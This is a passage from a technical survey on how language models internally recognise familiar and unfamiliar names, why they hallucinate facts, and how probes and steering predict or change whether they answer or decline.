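Suppose hidden states had two numbers and the dictionary held the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third alone. Both versions rebuild it exactly, but with λ at 1 the loss is 2 using two features and 1 using one, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that a direction that often appears alone like this corresponds to one concept that people can name.

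### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 complete sentences about each name's attributes, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels must be wrong, since a model can correctly guess attributes of a name that did not appear in its training data.

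They then applied SAEs to the hidden state at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

*s* = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

A feature that fires on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. For features that detect unknown names, the score is the unknown rate minus the known rate. A feature for famous basketball players would score well on players without detecting known names in general, so Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

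Scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. In the 2B model, the top-scoring features are in layers 13 and 15, between the early attention heads that assemble the name and the heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract facts about it. The known-name feature fires on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature fires on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan".

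A further check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. One of the models tested was Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model on which Ferrando and colleagues repeated the work.

| Share of songs on which the feature fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The pattern is as expected, but the unknown-name feature did not activate on nearly half of the songs in both Gemma models, so its failure to activate on a name is weak evidence that the name is known to the model.

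A famous title is easy to predict from its first few words, so a feature that responded only to predictable tokens would appear to recognise famous titles. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' strength with the probability of each token across a large sample of web text. The correlation did not exceed 0.07 in any of the three models, so token probability explains almost none of the features' behaviour.

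### Steering and attention

To test whether the features affect what a model does, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. When they added a multiple of the unknown-name direction to the hidden states from the last token of the name onwards, the model declined almost every question. Altering the model's weights so that no component could write in that direction made it decline far less often. Adding the known-name direction lowered the rate of declining only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, while the steered model made up an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the known-name direction did not reduce declining at all.

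The directions came from SAEs trained on the base model, which had only been pre-trained, but they also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training, which included examples of declining to answer, reused a distinction the model had already learned in pre-training.

They steered the model strongly, setting α between 400 and 550, which makes the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. In their sample outputs, the effect varied with α. Without steering, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model. At α = 200, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. At α = 500, within the range used for the main results, it called him a professional soccer player.

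Steering also changed the recall mechanism. The heads that extract attributes normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones, so they copy more from the hidden states of known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even for famous names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. To test whether any large change to the hidden state would have the same effect, Ferrando and colleagues compared each direction with ten random SAE features. The known-name direction raised attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown-name direction lowered attention more than nine of the ten did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten did in Llama, but more than only one did in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown-name feature worked much better. Recognition may therefore affect how much the model retrieves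 about a name, as well as whether it declines to answer.

### Declining by default

A model could answer unless something marks a name as unknown, or decline unless something marks it as known. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the second arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Anthropic's researchers traced how features in one layer raise or lower features in later layers on particular prompts. They found a group of "can't answer" features that any question from a user switches on. When the question contains a name, "unknown name" features strengthen this group, and they too are active unless something suppresses them.

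Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies that he plays basketball. The invented name Michael Batkin activates nothing that suppresses the group, so Haiku declines. When the researchers activated the known-entity features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport, often chess. Weakening those features on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

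This arrangement suggests how a hallucination can begin. The features that suppress declining respond to the name, but the user has asked for a particular fact about it. Anthropic concludes that a familiar name can switch off the default of declining by mistake when the model knows little else about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Known-entity features were active on this question, though more weakly than for Jordan, and Haiku declined when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

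Not every model seems to decline by default. When *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects of varying fame, some usually declined if the name was obscure, while others always wrote a confident biography. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched a small model's SAE features and found several for the polite, apologetic phrasing of refusals, but none that marked an invented answer.

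Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found nearly the reverse of Haiku's arrangement in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of each question, they subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention from the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer. They then calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward block contributed to this margin. Components in earlier layers shifted the margin towards answering, and later ones shifted it back, often by too little. On average, the margin still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. Most of these questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer or because a needed passage was missing, so they don't directly test name recognition. Even so, Haiku's default probably reflects how Anthropic trained it, and other developers'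 models may well lack it.

### Features at their ordinary strength

Adding a vector twice as long as the hidden state may trigger computations that never occur in normal use. Anthropic's researchers also needed interventions much stronger than the features' usual values, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the two features from Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that the features detect known and unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75, and that strong steering works, raising abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the last token of the name, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

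A second test exchanged values between matched questions. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on questions about unknown names than on similar questions about known ones. If a feature produces this gap, then copying its value from the unknown name into the known name's question should produce more abstention. Che and Li measured the result as

share transferred = rise in abstention after copying / natural gap

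The share was 12% for the unknown-name feature, or about 3 of the 28 points, and 5% for the known-name feature. Copying values the other way, to remove abstention, eliminated 7% and 20% of the gap, respectively. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

The known-name feature also did not explain recall. Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as BFP4F. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias closed nearly all of this gap, while copying only the known-name feature closed none of it.

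These results count against the two features as the mechanism, but not against recognition as such. Che and Li also built a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of known names from that of unknown ones, which is the same recipe as the simple probe *w*. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a name's position along this direction transferred 89% of the gap, although removing it eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. The information does affect abstention in both models, then, but it is spread more widely than a single SAE feature. (In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that directions which separate real from invented names almost perfectly are close to perpendicular to one that produces a refusal.)

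### Familiarity and training exposure

A probe that separates famous names from invented ones might be responding to how the names look. One way to check is to keep the names the same and change what the model has read. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, did this with 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented Polish names of similar token length. The probe used the hidden state at the end of a Polish question such as "Who is …?"

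In all four model families Brzezinka tested, the probe separated real names from invented ones. The families differed in how closely its scores tracked fame, measured by visits to the name's Wikipedia page. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.57 for Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, but only 0.09 and 0.11 for the general multilingual models Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. The questions had not changed, so the rise must come from what the models had learned.

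Changing the language of the question made little difference. A probe trained on Polish questions kept at least 96% of its AUROC on English questions about the same names. When the names were also new to the probe, it kept 98 to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74 to 93% in the two Gemma-4 models.

Of the twelve models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Strong steering along a familiarity direction made it decline more often on well-known names, from 24% to 100%, and less often on unknown names, from 73% to zero, so the kind of steering that worked on Gemma 2 also works on a 2026 model. Qwen3-14B confidently made up an answer to every question about obscure names, although a probe could separate real names from invented ones in its hidden states.

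### Specific answers about invented names

People who are unsure of a fact often give a vaguer answer. Someone who has only heard that Allan Peiper is an Australian cyclist can say that he was born in Australia without naming the state. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) call this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be as informative as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. They tested whether language models have the information needed to retreat in this way, and whether the models do so.

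They used Pythia, a series of older models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training text is public. The prompts covered eight relations, including where a person was born, who owns a product and what position an athlete plays. For each real name, another language model invented names from a similar background, such as Australian-sounding names to replace Peiper's. In a sample, the typical real name appeared between about 100 and 2,000 times in the training text, depending on the relation, and the typical invented name appeared at most twice.

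A linear probe at the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters, and somewhat less well in smaller ones. The probe worked best at layers just before the middle, which roughly matches the result for Gemma 2. Since a language model wrote the invented names, the probe may be partly detecting regularities in their style. The names were also labelled only as real or invented, so a real name counts as inside the knowledge boundary even if the model never learned the fact in question.

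A second probe, placed just before the answer, predicted whether the model would write something specific, like "Victoria", or something general, like "a region in Australia". Both kinds of information were therefore available, but the models did not combine them. They gave specific answers about invented people nearly as readily as about real ones. Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities of complete answers to rule out the possibility that an unlucky first word explained this result. The larger models gave a wrong specific answer a higher probability than a correct general one, while the smallest models gave the general one a higher probability. The Pythia models were not trained to decline questions, so their behaviour mainly reflects the text they imitate, and encyclopedias and news reports rarely say that a person was born "in a region".

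### Concepts that do not exist

Chat models do have such training. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models, nearly all of them chat models, on more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names. They recombined pieces of real terms to make new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "entermolecule chemistry", and made new names in a similar way, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those with no match in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination.

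The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Averaged over six widely used open models, the hallucination rate was 16% when the question was whether the thing exists and 33% when it was what the thing means. The gap was wider in some stronger models. These are the rates for invented terms:

| Model | "Does X exist?" | "What does X mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
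| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always denied that an invented term exists when asked directly, but explained its meaning about a third of the time when the question assumed it was real. These explanations cannot be due only to the model failing to recognise the term as unfamiliar. Part of the difference may come from caution, since a model that tends to deny things will do well on the direct question whether or not it can tell invented terms from real ones. Consistent with this, Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also abstained more on common real ones.

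Larger models were not reliably better. When asked where an invented event or place was, Qwen 3 hallucinated 16% of the time with 14 billion parameters and 43% with 32 billion. A search engine helps because a search for an invented term usually finds nothing. It helps less with rare real terms that return a few poor matches.

Invented concepts seem to be a fair substitute for obscure real ones in tests of abstention. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare real concepts, which had at most 15 matches in the collection, and at only 0.32 with those for common ones.

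The kind of fact requested also affects how often a model invents an answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about invented subjects, covering 15 relations. The models invented answers more often for relations that have a simple, regular structure in the models' hidden states, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. A plausible reason is that a regular relation yields a likely answer even when the subject provides no information.

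### Skills and fields

Name recognition concerns the recall of stored facts, and a model can succeed or fail at other tasks regardless of it. A current model can solve the school word problem about Natalia even though no model has any facts about her. A model that recognises Albert Einstein and recalls that he was born in 1879 still has to work out whether 1879 is a prime number, and recognising his name doesn't indicate whether it will succeed. Many questions in mathematics and programming contain no name at all. In ordinary web text, the two Gemma 2 2B features each fire on only about one token in 200.

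Ferrando and colleagues warn that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to factual recall. To find a signal that predicts errors, they searched the hidden states of an earlier Gemma chat model at the end of the question instead of at the name, and found a different feature. It separated right from wrong answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

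Recognising a field's terms is not a reliable sign of competence in that field either. A model may recognise every term in a question about contract law and still apply the law badly, because the terms appear in far more documents than correct applications of them do. Extra training on a field's text does not reliably make a model better at spotting invented terms. In Jung and Gonen's tests, SaulLM-7B, a legal model built on Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, against 64% for Mistral itself. BioMistral also did worse than Mistral on invented medical terms (76% against 67%), although MedGemma did much better than the general Gemma 3 model of the same size (47% against 90%). Invented terms are made from pieces of real ones, and a model trained on more of the field's text will have encountered those pieces more often.

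## Wrong answers about familiar subjects

A model can recognise a name and still get the facts about it wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both on the same names in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Before any answer began, the models' internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every size. But of 42 famous athletes, the models described 0, 2, 10 and 19 correctly, from smallest to largest, when all five sampled answers had to be right. Even under a lenient scheme, the smallest model passed on only 6 athletes and the largest on 33. The small models usually identified the athlete but invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

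Telling right answers from wrong ones about the famous athletes was much harder. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model. Brzezinka calls this result only suggestive, because results varied from model to model and in one case the probe scored below the range that shuffled labels would produce by chance.

### Blocking the subject

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that wrong answers arise in two ways, and they built a test to separate them. They use examples like the following. Barack Obama's name appears near "Chicago" in many documents, so a model that relies on this association will correctly say that he taught law there but will also say that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. If the same model says that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is probably just supplying a plausible city.

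They had LLaMA-3-8B, an open Meta model from 2024, complete 12,293 short prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Since recall normally depends on attention to the name, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the name's tokens for each wrong answer, ran the prompt again and compared the model's next-token probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*). They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

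JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = sum over tokens of *P* log(*P*/*M*)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. Suppose only two answers are possible. If blocking the name changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.53. If it changes them from 50% and 50% to 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.007, so the name has little influence on the answer.

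An error counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This threshold is high, since many correct answers must also fall below it. Some unassociated errors therefore probably still depend on the name, but less strongly.

| Prompts | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 11% | 60% |
| Least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
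| Most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model makes far fewer errors about popular people, measured by monthly visits to their Wikipedia pages, but a larger share of its errors about them come from misleading associations. The share is about 29% for the most popular subjects and 1% for the least popular. A model can form such an association only with a person who appears fairly often in its training data.

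### The overlap with correct recall

In LLaMA's hidden states, associated errors look much like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues compared the last-token hidden states within each group at layer 25 using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because each state contained a lot of information about a particular person. It was about 0.5 for unassociated errors, whose states mostly reflected the prompts' shared wording because little information about the person reached the last token.

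Some of this resemblance follows from the definition, because an error counted as associated only if it depended on attention to the name. But Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states directly, at the name and at the last token, and found that the same places mattered for associated errors as for correct answers.

They then trained detectors to separate each type of error from correct answers, with 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples of each. The values are AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

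| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Token probability and popularity don't help find associated errors. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree does a little better, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones. Results were similar for a second model, Mistral-7B, whose best probe reached 0.63 on associated errors.

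Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. The word "mainly" is needed because the hidden states do contain some information about associated errors. The best LLaMA probe on these errors has a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. The evidence is also limited to four relations between people and facts, tested in short completions by two small models that did no reasoning first.

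A detector can do well on average while missing most of these errors. A filter that removed every unassociated error from LLaMA's answers and nothing else would be better than any real probe, yet 29% of the 4,912 remaining answers would still be wrong. Among the remaining answers about the most popular subjects, 21% would be wrong. A model can therefore be unreliable in parts of a field that its training covered well, even though its hidden states there look much as they do when it recalls a fact correctly.

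Training the model to decline also worked poorly for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, with the wrong answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then declined 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among prompts it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the rate for new associated errors only to 33%. The hidden states for associated errors differ so much from one person to the next that the model had little common pattern to learn.

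### Creating the association on purpose

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors after the model had made them, so other differences between the groups might explain why one is harder to detect. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the association directly. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small models on texts about some of them. Each attribute was the one assigned to the person's surname with probability ρ and was otherwise random, so a higher ρ made surnames more predictive.

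As ρ rose, every tested detector got worse, including perplexity and linear probes. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unseen people also worked less well, and the models became less accurate about the people they had been trained on. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

Even a well-calibrated model's confidence can fail to reveal which of its answers about familiar subjects are wrong. Suppose nine in ten people in the training text whose surnames end in "-kov" were born in Russia. A model that gives Russia a probability of 90% for a new person with such a name is perfectly calibrated, but it will be confidently wrong about one such person in ten, and nothing in the surname distinguishes that person from the other nine.

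Wang and colleagues tested real models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly each question's subject is associated with the model's answer, dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. As this ratio rose, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models rated themselves more confident and repeated the same answer more often. Some of that confidence may be justified, since well-documented facts also produce high ratios. But in the two smaller models, where the researchers could test probes, the detectors also got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and at the highest ratios most were barely better than chance.

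### Errors on facts the model has

When a model gives a wrong answer about a familiar subject, it may never have learned the right answer, or it may have learned it and produced something else. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for the second case in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each trivia question six times and counted the fact as known only if all six answers were right. Then they asked the questions about known facts again with a different, harmless introduction.

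The models now got 4 to 14% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

To test whether these errors differ from ignorance, Simhi and colleagues steered the models along the direction from wrong answers towards right ones. Steering adds no new facts, so it should mostly help where the model already contains the right fact. It corrected between 13% and 21% of errors on known facts, and between 5% and 7% of errors on questions the model had got wrong all six times. The difference supports the classification, although steering left most errors of both types uncorrected.

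Models were highly certain of many of their errors on known facts. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its margin over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers vary in meaning. They counted an answer as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 9% and 43% of the errors did. Chat training seems to make this worse. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B, was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

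Naturally, methods that withhold uncertain answers missed many of these cases, and prompting the model to reflect on its answer did even worse. Linear probes lost much less accuracy on these cases. A probe trained on errors from one style of introduction also worked almost as well on errors from the others. These results are more encouraging for internal signals than Cheang and colleagues' results, but the two tests differ. In the transfer test, the probe used the hidden state at the end of the completed answer. The model also had the right fact in every case, which may leave a trace that is absent when it has learned only a misleading association. And the introductions were designed to induce errors, so mistakes in ordinary use may look different.

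In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) divide confident errors in a similar way. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question, with no added hints, gets the right answer, and a confabulation if no rewording does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods on two models and found that methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Confabulations were also hard to detect, but the models' hidden states gave more information about them than the output did.

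### Facts the model cannot combine

A model can also answer a question incorrectly even when it can state every fact the question requires. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave a prestigious lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and asks whether this is Albert Einstein or Edward Witten. The answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers also ask the model whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. The study calls these direct yes-or-no questions "probes", but they are not classifiers on hidden states.

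| Model and setting | Wrong on the combined question | Share of these errors with both direct answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 78% |
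| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 80% |

The shares in the last column may be somewhat too high, because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the others. Still, every model made many errors despite answering both direct questions correctly. Extra thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all.

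When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings and had an error rate of 3.4% in the worst. The models can therefore compare facts they are given, but often fail to retrieve and apply the decisive fact by themselves. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association, such as the one between Einstein and physics prizes, outweighs the word "never". A general preference for famous names does not explain the errors, since every model made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. But the evidence is behavioural, and they did not trace the errors inside these models.

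Models make similar errors about everyday situations. Hu and colleagues report that when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, as one would for most short trips, although the car has to be there. On 500 two-choice questions of this sort, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Training text is full of short trips, receipts and repairs, so the errors are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the subject.

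The models' stated confidence gave little warning of the errors about scientists. GPT-5.2 with low thinking averaged 91 out of 100 when right and 84 when wrong, and DeepSeek without reasoning averaged 85 in both cases. Hu and colleagues could test hidden-state detectors only on a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, where three methods had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. On questions where the model had both facts, the best of them reached 0.73. A program that compared each answer with both scientists' profiles reached 0.99.

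## Predicting success before answering

A warning that an answer will be wrong is most useful before the model starts writing, because the system can then search for the fact, pass the question to a larger model or decline, without first generating an answer it will discard. A detector that works this early can use only the question and the hidden states that the model computes while processing it.

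### Training a model to estimate its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether their own answers to a question would be correct. They called this predicted probability P(IK), short for "I know". They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, sampling every token from its predicted probabilities, and counted the correct answers. They then added a second output alongside the model's next-token output and trained it to estimate, at the last token of the question, the share of answers that were correct.

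If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". When the new output gives the question a probability *q*, the total loss over these copies is

loss = −20 log *q* − 10 log(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 20.8 at *q* = 0.5 and 25.1 at *q* = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 19.1 at *q* = 2/3. Training therefore pushes the output towards the model's actual success rate on the question.

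A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100 is right about 75% of the time if it picks at random. Training also changed the whole model, not just the new output. The P(IK) results therefore show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not how much of the necessary information its hidden states contained before training.

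The largest model had 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Kadavath and colleagues trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a task where the model must supply the last word of a passage. The table gives AUROCs, counting a question as positive if the model answers it correctly more than half the time.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
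|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Training on trivia helped with every other task, but by different amounts. The high score on arithmetic may be easier to achieve than it seems, because sums with longer numbers look harder to any reader. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, so the rise from 0.624 to 0.752 came entirely from training on other tasks. Larger models also transferred better than smaller ones.

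Calibration transferred poorly to new tasks. The version trained on trivia gave nearly all LAMBADA questions a low score, whether or not the model could answer them, and was underconfident on most other new tasks. The version trained on all four tasks was overconfident on GSM8K.

P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. The 52B model's P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The subject was just as obscure, so P(IK) did not depend only on how well known a subject is. Across many trivia questions, adding the relevant article raised P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

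Hints had a similar effect on word problems. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct worked solution. It was lower when the hint led to a wrong answer, though such hints still partly misled the model. It also fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. This is fairly good evidence that the score tracks whether the model can answer given what is in its prompt. It is less clear whether the score tracks the particular model's ability or just the difficulty of the task, and a comparison of two differently pre-trained models found only a small difference between them.

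### A direction that predicts success

P(IK) required retraining Anthropic's private models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of unmodified open models already separate questions the model will answer correctly from those it won't. They used the difference-of-means probe, which scores a hidden state by how far it lies from the midpoint *m* along the direction *w*.

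A probe trained on one subject can behave very differently on others. Suppose each hidden state had two numbers, with the averages for three kinds of question shown in the table below. The trivia averages give a *w* of (3, 4), with a length of 5, and an *m* of (2.5, 3). The average hidden state for city questions the model answers correctly differs from *m* by (−1.5, 0), so it scores (−1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = −0.9.

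| Questions | Average when right | Average when wrong | Trivia probe's score, right | Trivia probe's score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Cities | (1, 3) | (−2, −1) | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Word problems | (6, −1) | (2, 2) | −1.1 | −1.1 |

For questions about cities, the probe still scores right answers above wrong ones, but both averages have moved below zero. It ranks the questions well, but keeping the threshold at zero would predict that the model fails on nearly all of them. For word problems, right and wrong answers differ in a direction perpendicular to *w*, so the probe can't separate them, although a probe trained on word problems could.

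Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found signs of both problems in real models. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 60,000 trivia questions, setting aside 10,000 of the questions to choose a layer. Early layers predicted success poorly. The AUROC rose until about the middle of the model and then levelled off, so the exact choice of a later layer made little difference. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

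The probe already worked well with 160 marked answers, and with 2,560 it matched a probe trained on nearly 50,000. Probes on larger models needed fewer examples than probes on smaller ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal has a simple linear form.

They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a classifier that predicts each model's success from an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's text. The other was verbalised confidence, where they prompted the model to give its chance of success from 0 to 100%. They trained the probe and the classifier only on trivia. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

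| Test questions | Probe | Text-embedding classifier | Verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

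On trivia, the text-embedding classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, without access to their hidden states, but it lost much of its accuracy on new subjects. The probe beat both alternatives for every model on people and cities, and for every model except Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's competence that the question's text does not. The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because the classifier may have learned patterns specific to trivia questions.

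The probe often still ranked questions well on a new subject, even when its threshold no longer worked there. On questions about cities, the probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84, but with a threshold chosen on trivia, it classified answers with an accuracy of only 0.50. A probe trained on questions about cities reached 0.77. Anyone using such a probe on a new subject will need some marked answers from that subject to reset the threshold.

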